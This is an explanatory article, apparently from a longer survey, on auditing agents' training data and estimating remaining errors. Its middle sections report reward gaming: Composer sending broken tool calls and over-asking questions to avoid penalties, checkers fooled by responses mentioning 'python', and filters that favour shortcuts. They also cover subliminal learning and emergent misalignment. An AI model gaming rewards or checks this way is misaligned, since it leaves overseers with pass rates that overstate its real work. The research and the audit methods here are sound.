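On six simulated tasks involving speed limits and obstacles, OSIL's policies were nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competitor's and still performed the tasks well. Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of unsafe examples on only one task, from 50 down to 5, and the results gradually worsened as the number fell. Somebody must recognize the behavior as unsafe and collect those examples, but a handful may be enough to start with.

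### Shortcuts that succeed

Burnwal and colleagues define their unsafe demonstrations as those with high reward and high safety cost. Plain behavior cloning on the large set also produced policies with high reward and high safety cost. A method that measured only success would not have flagged these policies.

This is a serious problem for CUPID and similar methods, because they would score an unsafe shortcut as valuable if it raises the success rate. Suppose a delivery car's run counts as a success if the parcel arrives on time. Runs with a full stop at a certain intersection succeed 95% of the time, and runs with a rolling stop succeed 98% of the time because they save a few seconds. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average scores are 0.90 and 0.96. If the policy rolls with probability *p*, the influence of one more demonstration is

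rolling stop: (1 − p) × 0.06

full stop: −p × 0.06

With 199 rolling stops and one full stop, *p* is 0.995. The influence is then +0.0003 for each rolling stop and −0.0597 for the full stop. CUPID would rank the only lawful demonstration as by far the most harmful and remove it first.

Crashes would not correct the ranking. If rolling through the intersection causes one additional collision per million passes, 100 test runs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a collision. Even with unlimited test runs, a collision would need a score of about −60,000 for the two kinds of stop to score equally.

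The other signals offer little protection. A car stopped at an empty intersection makes no progress, so SCIZOR might remove the stop from the data. Demo-SCORE's classifier could learn that standing still is slightly more common in failed runs. A software agent's habit of clicking through security warnings could likewise be scored as valuable. If the company also trains on the agent's own successful runs, the score gives the agent an incentive to take the shortcut.

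However, CUPID's mathematics also works with scores other than success. A company could apply the stop-sign rule to every test run and give −1 to any run that breaks it. The rolling stop's average score would then be −1 instead of 0.96, its influence would become −0.0095, and the full stop's influence would rise to +1.89. CUPID could find the demonstrations that taught the policy to roll even if every test run broke the rule, much as it corrected the box policy after 25 failures in a row. The dataset would still need some full stops, because that correction worked only with the help of 40 demonstrations that showed another way to move the box.

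## What changes when the agent generates its own training data?

Rewarding a shortcut does lasting damage when each new agent learns from the last one. A company that has deployed an agent soon has far more recordings of the agent than of people, and they cost little to collect. It can filter these runs, train a new agent on the ones that pass, deploy that agent and repeat the process. Waymo's critic already searches driverless trips for behavior to improve. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a simple robotic version of this loop as a baseline. A general-purpose robot policy attempts each task 30 times in simulation, then trains by behavior cloning on its own successes.

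When an agent trains on its own filtered data, the filter screens behavior that it helped to shape, so a slight bias toward passing one kind of error takes effect again in every round. With human recordings, a filter's mistakes affect only one dataset.

### An error over three generations

Suppose an office agent pays invoices. In a correct run, it compares the invoice with the purchase order and then pays. In a shortcut run, it pays without comparing. In a failed run, it pays nothing. An automated judge checks for a confirmed payment within a time limit. It passes 60% of correct runs, because the comparison makes some runs exceed the limit. It passes 90% of shortcut runs and 5% of failed ones. Each new agent reproduces the mixture of runs it trained on.

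| Agent | Correct | Shortcut | Failed | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on human recordings | 70.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 47.8% |
| Second | 88.0% | 9.4% | 2.6% | 61.4% |
| Third | 86.0% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| Fourth | 80.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

The first round is mostly a real improvement, since the failures nearly disappear. In later rounds, the share of correct runs falls while the pass rate keeps rising, so a company that tracked only the pass rate would see an improvement every round.

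If *s* and *c* are the shares of shortcut and correct runs, and p_s and p_c are their pass rates, then each round gives

s_new / c_new = (p_s / p_c) · (s / c)

Here the ratio of shortcuts to correct runs grows by half each round, and shortcuts outnumber correct runs after seven rounds. A much stricter judge that passed 9% of shortcuts and 6% of correct runs would produce the same growth.

The drift is slower when pass rates are closer. Suppose a company trains its car to copy every stop at which the human supervisor did not take over. Supervisors get impatient and take over at 4% of full stops, but they take over at only 1% of rolling stops. If the car starts with equal numbers of both, rolling stops make up 58% after 10 rounds and 82% after 50.

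Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They studied image generators that retrain on the pictures users pick. If users choose among very many outputs, and r(x) measures how much they like output *x*, its probability in the next generation is

p_new(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

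The average of e^r rises each round, and it rises more when the outputs differ more in appeal. In the end, only outputs with the highest score remain. In the invoice example, the pass rate replaces e^r, so the agent would eventually take the shortcut every time.

Keeping human recordings in the training data limits the drift. If half of every training set came from the original recordings, the shortcut's share would level off at about 12%. However, failed runs would stay at about 13%, because the original recordings contain them too.

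*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a related bound for models that label new data for their successors. If training increases a bias by at most δ, and each round adds *m* examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the model, the total increase is at most

δ · (m + k) / m

That is 2δ when there are equal numbers of human and agent examples, but 100δ when only one example in a hundred is human, which gives little reassurance to a company whose agents produce nearly all of its data.

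Measuring the drift requires a judgment from outside the loop. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small language model solve math problems while a stronger one checked its solutions without the answer key. They then trained the small model on corrections of the rejected solutions. Throughout, the checker's judgments implied that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, while the true figure, measured with the answer key, was between 14% and 32%. The experiment shows how far a filter's own estimate can be from the truth. It does not reproduce the invoice example, since it was a single training run and the small model got worse because the corrections damaged it.

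Rajput and colleagues also found that better models made errors that were harder to catch. The same checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. An unchanged filter that works well on the first agent may therefore miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves.

Checking more than the outcome can help. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a math solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, even though one step contains the error 9 × 5 = 50. A filter that checks only the answer keeps this solution as training data, while a program that recalculates every step rejects it. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to require evidence that it opened the purchase order.

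### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on what happens when customers use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor deploys a version of the agent and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into scores.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights according to these scores.
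4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions and deploys it if the results are good.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day. In a comparison test with users, the method made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Two failures came from the way Cursor collected and scored the data. One involved "tool calls", which Composer uses to read files and run commands, and which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer never got a negative score for those examples. Composer then learned to send broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

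The other failure came from scoring the agent's edits. Composer could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by not editing, and it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions would have been useful, but the score never penalized further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of editing.

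Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because real users complain and their complaints serve as bug reports. That is plausible when an agent won't edit code, but less convincing when it introduces a security hole. Users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, and a hole might not be discovered for months.

Simulated training has similar problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions versions of the model that left long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits during training and occasionally adds rewards to correct them.

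### What carries over to imitation

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which can make an action less likely as well as more likely, and this explains the broken calls. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and training scores a success +1 and a failure −1. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call removes the example, so it effectively scores 0. Because 0 is higher than −0.6, training makes the agent replace honest attempts with broken calls.

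Imitation on filtered runs has no negative scores. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes its objective as

J(π) = Σ_(τ ∈ T⁺) μ(τ) · R(τ) · log π(τ)

T⁺ is the set of runs with a positive score, μ(τ) is how often run τ occurs in the data, and R(τ) is its score. Every other run has a weight of zero, whether it is a failed attempt or a broken call, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the call. If it broke 5% of its calls by accident, the next agent would have no examples of that to copy. Cursor's first failure would not occur in this form.

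Filtering self-generated data can change an agent's behavior without giving any response a negative score, as long as some behaviors pass the filter more often than others. Suppose a filter keeps every response that the user did not undo or complain about, and this passes 60% of risky edits and 95% of clarifying questions. An agent that initially asks questions in 10% of risky cases would ask them in 31% after three rounds of training on the filtered data, if it matches the proportions in that data each time.

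Discarding failures also removes most of the difficult work. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, had a small language model attempt 100 counting problems 192 times each and trained it on its correct solutions. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions. On new hard problems, the original model was right 29.0% of the time. Three versions trained by imitation scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and three trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model. A high pass rate in an audited training set may come mostly from easy tasks.

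Reinforcement learning makes better use of failures, but it also makes the agent better at finding errors in the filter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which do not depend on what the agent did, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of its response. An agent can exploit a systematic error by learning to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic checker errors on long sums with decimals. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer that was close enough, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stopped. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models wrote imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The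 checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

The distinction also matters for imitation. In the invoice example, the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, but these runs still disappear within three rounds because correct runs pass far more often. The shortcut becomes more common because the judge passes it more often than correct runs. An auditor should therefore measure the pass rate for each known kind of error and compare it with the pass rate for correct runs.

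### Two incidents at AI companies

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest public account of a fault spreading through self-generated data, though the fault was harmless. It explains why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits, but the numbers did not seem alarming at the time.

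After GPT-5.4, the habit of mentioning goblins was more obvious, and OpenAI staff looked at where it occurred. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creatures. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favored the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

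That reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, but the habit also grew outside that setting, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning (further training by imitation), and the model then uses the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

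OpenAI retired the setting, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The case suggests that an audit should compare habits across model generations and settings, because one mention of a goblin in one response gave no reason for concern. This fault was also easy to search for because it involved distinctive words, an advantage most audits lack.

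According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error, which involved the reward more than the training examples, also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier technical error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. When a reward can depend on the reasoning, training may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make that reasoning weaker evidence for any critic that reads it to judge a run.

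### Traits in data that looks clean

No keyword search would help with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Their design, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, works like this:

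1. Researchers instruct a language model to love something, such as owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter removes every answer that refers to the trait or has the wrong format.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. A second student trains on numbers from a model without the instruction, as a control.
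6. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favorite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect with number sequences, code and written reasoning, and for misaligned behavior as well as animal preferences. In the repeat, one teacher's instruction was about Donald Trump. Its student, a Qwen model, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

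In a test on the panda data, a classifier trained to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control's had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Language-model judges had also failed to identify the trait in the original study, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. This makes it more likely to mention owls in conversation and, through quirks of that particular model, slightly changes which numbers it chooses. A student with the same quirks can reproduce the numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of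 owls. In a different model, the same numbers do not correspond to the same shift.

Hadley and Gultepe's results fit this account. They added random noise to a model's weights before making both the teacher and the student from it, so both had the same extra quirks. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

An agent that trains on its own runs usually meets the condition, because each generation starts from the same base model or from the previous generation. If two offices used identical filters, the one that took its data from an unrelated model would face less of this risk.

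The 2026 studies also found that the effect was smaller in Google's Gemma, almost absent in the European model Ministral, and reversed for a few animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks tried, so it is not limited to numbers. But those students were trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

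Subliminal learning may depend on LoRA-style training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA-style training. The effect also varied with context. One student model named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the standing instruction it had trained with, but in only 0.9% under another. A company that retrains all of its agent's weights is probably at less risk from subliminal learning, although OpenAI's models also showed the effect, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

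Small changes to the data can destroy the hidden signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text was enough. Behavioral data, such as a steering angle or a click on "Submit", is harder to paraphrase.

### Narrow faults with wide effects

Emergent misalignment starts from data that is visibly bad, but only in one area. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

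The mixture formula for behavior cloning assumes that bad examples affect only the situations in which they occur. If emergent misalignment occurred in office agents, training on recordings of a worker clicking through security warnings could also change how the agent handles customers' data. An auditor who tested the agent only on security warnings would miss this change.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some with a deliberate flaw, and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehavior. In the data held out for testing, about 22% of the combinations showed a clear increase in misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models,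 mostly among the largest.

The measurements are also easy to misinterpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured misalignment rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalized, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior.

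### Reading the data through the model

If an auditor cannot tell from the text what a dataset will teach, they can examine its effect inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one tool for this, persona vectors, in 2025. Researchers record a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it does not. The average difference gives a direction for that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in training and still influence the model's behavior after all later stages.

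*DataShield* (2026) uses a similar direction for compliance, which is the tendency to go along with a request, to find training examples that weaken a model's safety. In simplified form, the score of an example is

score = (h_response − h_prompt) · v / |v|

Here h_response is the average internal activity over the response, and h_prompt is the activity at the end of the prompt. A high score means the response moves the model toward compliance, even if its text looks harmless.

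Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested whether internal activity can reveal what text judges miss. They used datasets that people and language models had already screened for any mention of the trait. Their method averages the model's internal activity over the dataset, adds a multiple of that average while the untrained model answers questions, and counts how often the trait appears. A keyword search and GPT-4o both put the risk at zero for all four datasets. The table shows how often the model named each favorite:

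| Favorite | Before training | After training | Predicted from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method detected three of the four changes, though it greatly underestimated the one for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise where there was a steep fall. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which an auditor could not pick out without knowing the answer. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source, and the researchers left the harder problem of finding a few bad examples in a mixed dataset for later.

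Other attempts at this kind of screening have had mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the trait in the original model's internal activity on the number sequences. The model's gradients did point toward the trait, but the researchers tested this on teachers whose internal activity they had altered directly. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to trace the trait to particular examples with gradient-based methods related to influence functions. These methods worked in some settings, but removing whole examples was less effective than removing individual tokens.

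In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had more success by working backward from the data to an instruction that would explain it. Their method searches for this instruction first as a string of numbers inside the model and then in words. In the standard experiment, it reliably recovered instructions that named the teacher's trait, such as a love of owls. An auditor can act on such an instruction much more easily than on a score.

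Analyzing the text more carefully can also help. Chen, Lee and colleagues had a language model search each dataset for corrupting patterns and rate how strongly and broadly each pattern pushed toward misbehavior. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with two other facts, including how common each kind of misbehavior was in earlier tests. Its predictions of which trained models would misbehave had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best language model when asked directly. The ratings also identified bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had passed.

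When the researchers used the ratings to remove examples from UltraChat, a collection of real training conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehavior. In open-ended conversations, they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.

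## How should human review be spent, and how many errors remain?

Automated ratings don't show how many bad records are left in a dataset after cleaning, so people have to judge some of the records to find out. Reviewers find the most errors by checking records that are likely to be wrong, but a random sample is best for estimating how many errors remain.

### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose a company has a million driving clips, 10,000 of them bad, and can afford 10,000 reviews. For now, assume that reviewers always judge correctly. The number of bad clips they find depends on how the company chooses what they watch:

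| How the company chooses clips | Assumption | Bad clips found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 100 |
| From disagreement flags | Driver and model err independently | 1,090 |
| From disagreement flags | Model has learned 80% of the drivers' errors | 250 |
| By the model's uncertainty (active learning) | Drivers err twice as often in uncertain clips | 200 |
| By anomaly score | AUROC of 0.97 | 5,270 |
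| By anomaly score | AUROC of 0.44 | 56 |

The disagreement rows use the flag rates from the shadow-mode example. The factor of two for active learning is a guess that assumes difficult situations cause more mistakes. Bedi measured the two AUROCs for isolation forests, the first on shaky movement and the second on dropped objects. Converting them to counts also requires assuming that the scores of good and bad clips follow bell curves of equal width.

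Anomaly scoring is both the best and the worst choice in this table. Which row applies depends on the kinds of errors in the data, and the company doesn't know that before it starts. Even in the best row, 4,730 bad clips stay in the dataset. It therefore makes sense to divide the reviews among methods that miss different things:

| Method | Main cost | Errors it suits | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
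| Random review | About 100 reviews per error found, if 1% of clips are bad | Any error that reviewers recognize | Very rare errors |
| Disagreement with a silent model | A model running in every car, and 9 to 40 reviews per error | Individual lapses | Mistakes that the model has learned from drivers |
| Active learning | Usually several trained models | Actions that a model finds improbable | Common habits, and clips that nobody can judge |
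| Anomaly scores | Little computation | Clumsy movement, labels that clash with behavior | Smooth mistakes and common habits |
| Written rules | Engineers' time for each rule, and accurate sensor data | Violations, however common | Anything without a rule, and justified exceptions |
| Learned critic | A trained model and trusted labels to test it | Failures with visible results | Whatever its teachers accepted |
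| Tracing failures to data | Test runs, and about as much computation as training | Recordings that make the agent fail | Shortcuts that succeed |

### Why some reviews must be random

Suppose the reviewers check 10,000 flagged clips and find 250 bad ones, or 2.5%. The company can infer that its 79,715 flagged clips include about 2,000 bad ones, but it has learned nothing about the other 920,285 clips. The low yield could mean that its drivers rarely make mistakes, or that the model makes the same mistakes they do. In this example, the model makes the same mistakes and leaves 8,000 bad clips unflagged.

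Reviewing 1,000 clips drawn at random from the unflagged ones would probably show whether the errors are independent, which reviewing more flagged clips would not. The sample would contain about nine bad clips, compared with one or none if the errors were independent. It would be wise to do this before using the other 9,000 reviews on flags that may not work.

A random sample supports this inference because every clip has the same known chance of selection, including clips with errors that nobody thought to look for. If a share *p* of *n* random clips is bad, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is roughly

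p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 bad clips in 10,000, that is 0.8% to 1.2%, or between 8,000 and 12,000 bad clips in the million.

Small samples are much less useful when errors are rare. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, looked for duplicate entries in a list of 858 restaurants. The list has 367,653 pairs, of which 106 were duplicates. A random 2% of the pairs contains about two duplicates on average. Each duplicate in the sample adds 50 to the estimated total, so their four samples gave very different estimates, even though every pair in them was labeled correctly.

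When reviewers find no errors in *n* random clips, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* clips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A company that finds no errors in 3,000 random clips can rule out a rate much above 0.1%, but a million clips could still include 1,000 bad ones.

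Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and they also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The guarantee is weaker for subgroups because they are smaller. If only 60 of the 3,000 clips show a stop sign and reviewers find no errors in them, the true error rate at stop signs could still be as high as 5%.

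The rule can also put an upper limit on the share of defects a detector catches. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Since it missed all 23, the gate probably catches at most 3/23, or 13%, of such defects.

### Weighting the sample

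A company can combine targeted and random review by dividing the clips into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. It then weights each group's error rate p_h by the group's share W_h of the whole dataset:

p = Σ W_h · p_h

margin = 1.96 √( Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

Here n_h is the number of reviews in group *h*. The table shows what happens if the company spends 5,000 reviews on flagged clips and 5,000 on unflagged ones:

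| | Independent errors | Model has learned 80% of driver errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of all clips | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Bad clips found among 5,000 flagged | 545 | 125 |
| Bad clips found among 5,000 unflagged | 3 | 43 |
| Error rate without weights | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Error rate with weights | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Margin | ±0.10 points | ±0.24 points |

The weighted estimate is right whether the flags work well or badly. If they work well, its margin of error is half that of 10,000 purely random reviews (±0.20 points), and reviewers find five times as many errors. If they work badly, the margin is slightly wider than with random review, which is acceptable when the filter's quality is unknown.

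The unflagged group also gives the error rate that would remain if the company deleted every flagged clip. With 43 bad clips in 5,000, that rate is between 0.6% and 1.1%.

Chung and colleagues used a similar design for data cleaning. Workers mostly saw records that software flagged as ambiguous, but they also saw some from outside that set. In the experiments, drawing 10% of the records from outside the set worked well.

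### Adding a critic's judgments

A learned critic can judge all million clips, but with unknown accuracy, while people can judge 10,000 of them well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method takes the critic's overall error rate and corrects it by the critic's average mistake on the clips that people reviewed:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ ( f(X_i) − Y_i )

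The verdict *f* is 1 if the critic judges a clip bad and 0 if it judges it good, and *Y* is the trusted label. The first sum covers the *N* clips that only the critic judged, and the second covers the *n* clips that people also judged.

Suppose the critic flags 0.98% of the unreviewed clips. In a random sample of 10,000, reviewers find 100 bad clips. The critic flagged 82 of these and 23 good clips, for a total of 105, five more than the reviewers found. The correction is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so the estimated share of bad clips is 0.98% − 0.05% = 0.93%.

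The benefit is a narrower margin:

1.96 √( σ²_(f−Y) / n + σ²_f / N )

σ² is the variance. Since *N* is huge, the second term hardly matters. The first term is small if the critic rarely differs from the reviewers. In this example the margin is ±0.13 points, and without the critic the company would need about 23,600 reviews to get the same margin.

This result holds however the critic works, even if it has learned the drivers' mistakes, because its failures show up in the reviewed sample and the method corrects for them. But the sample must be random, and the critic must not have trained on it.

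When errors are rare, however, a critic has to be very accurate to be worth using. It helps only if it makes fewer mistakes, roughly, than there are bad clips. If it flagged 60 of the 100 bad clips and 200 good ones, it would be right 97.6% of the time, yet the margin would grow to ±0.30 points, and the company would do better to ignore it.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the critic counts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes the estimate as

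θ = Ȳ + λ ( p_all − p_sample )

where Ȳ is the error rate that people found in the sample, and the other two terms are the shares of clips that the critic flags in the full dataset and in the sample. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human reviews, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. For the less accurate critic, the best λ is about 0.22, which gives a margin of ±0.18 points, slightly better than reviews alone. A company without a good critic can use the reviewed clips to train one as well as to correct it, with a method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). This gives narrower margins than setting aside part of the labels for training.

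### Counting what two methods both find

Companies often have only lists of errors that different tools found, not a random sample. Capture–recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the idea to 1896, when Petersen devised it to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

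Suppose reviewers confirm 600 errors that a rule flagged and 400 that a silent model flagged, with 120 on both lists. The model found 20% of the errors on the rule's list. If it also found 20% of all errors, then its 400 are a fifth of the total:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m = 600 · 400 / 120 = 2,000

The two lists contain 880 different errors, so 1,120 are still in the data.

This calculation assumes that the methods work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 errors, as in the review example, and the two methods find 600 and 400 of them. If the methods were independent, about 24 errors would be on both lists. But both methods may mostly catch the obvious cases. If an error on the rule's list were therefore five times as likely as the average error to be on the model's list, 120 errors would be on both, and the estimate would be 2,000, one fifth of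 the true number.

Errors that neither method can find do not affect the estimate. If a hundred thousand rolling stops were added to the dataset and neither method flagged them, the three counts and the estimate would stay the same.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which reviews the method's use on official registers, cites earlier work showing that neither assumption can be tested directly. A third list helps because it shows whether errors on the first list appear on the second more often than expected. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources.

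Even three reviewers may be too few. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

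The estimate can also be too high. A smoothness score that finds only jerky driving and a rule that finds only speeding would have few errors in common, and the small overlap would suggest that many more errors remain unfound. False alarms have the same effect, because a second method will rarely repeat them. In a simulation by Chung and colleagues, workers looked for 100 duplicates among 1,000 pairs. A related method, which uses the number of errors found by only one worker, estimated the total at 99.6. When workers also mistook 1% of good pairs for duplicates, the estimate rose to 131. Reviewers should therefore confirm every error before it goes on a list.

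If the company also has a random sample, it can use the sample to check the capture–recapture estimate. If the sample implies at least 8,000 errors but the capture–recapture estimate is 2,000, both detectors are missing the same errors.

### When reviewers miss errors

All these calculations assume that reviewers are always right, but people miss errors, and they miss a larger share when errors are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips a third of a second long and judged whether a hazard required an immediate response. When 4% of the clips contained a hazard, participants who got feedback on their answers missed even the most dangerous ones at least twice as often as when half of the clips did. The effect was smaller without feedback, and auditors can replay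 clips, so its size may differ in an audit. Still, reviewers are especially likely to miss errors in a random sample where only 1% of the clips are bad. Mixing flagged and unflagged clips, without telling reviewers which is which, should help a little.

Reviewers still miss errors when they have more time and experience. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and still caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The models also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

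If a company knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct for that with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of bad clips that reviewers reject, and specificity (Sp) is the share of good clips that they accept. If the true error rate is π, reviewers reject this share of all clips:

p = Se · π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

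π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose reviewers reject 120 of 10,000 random clips, catch 70% of bad clips and wrongly reject 0.5% of good ones. The corrected error rate is (0.012 − 0.005) / 0.695, or 1.0%. About 50 of the 120 rejected clips were good, and reviewers missed about 30 bad ones.

The corrected rate depends heavily on how often reviewers wrongly reject good clips. If they reject 1% of good clips instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, and if they reject more than 1.2%, it becomes negative. Measuring a false-rejection rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 clips known to be good, nearly twice the company's review budget.

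Published uses of the formula show the same weakness. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalog rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had much better data and measured a specificity of 91 out of 94 for a classifier that recognized similar pairs of review comments. On data with a true rate of 1%, that classifier would flag about 4%. One more mistake among the 94 test cases would have made the corrected rate negative, so the formula is better suited to common errors than to rare ones.

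It also fails when a detector flags nothing. For the ordering agent's gate, *p* was zero, so the corrected rate was zero or less, even though people had confirmed 23 defects.

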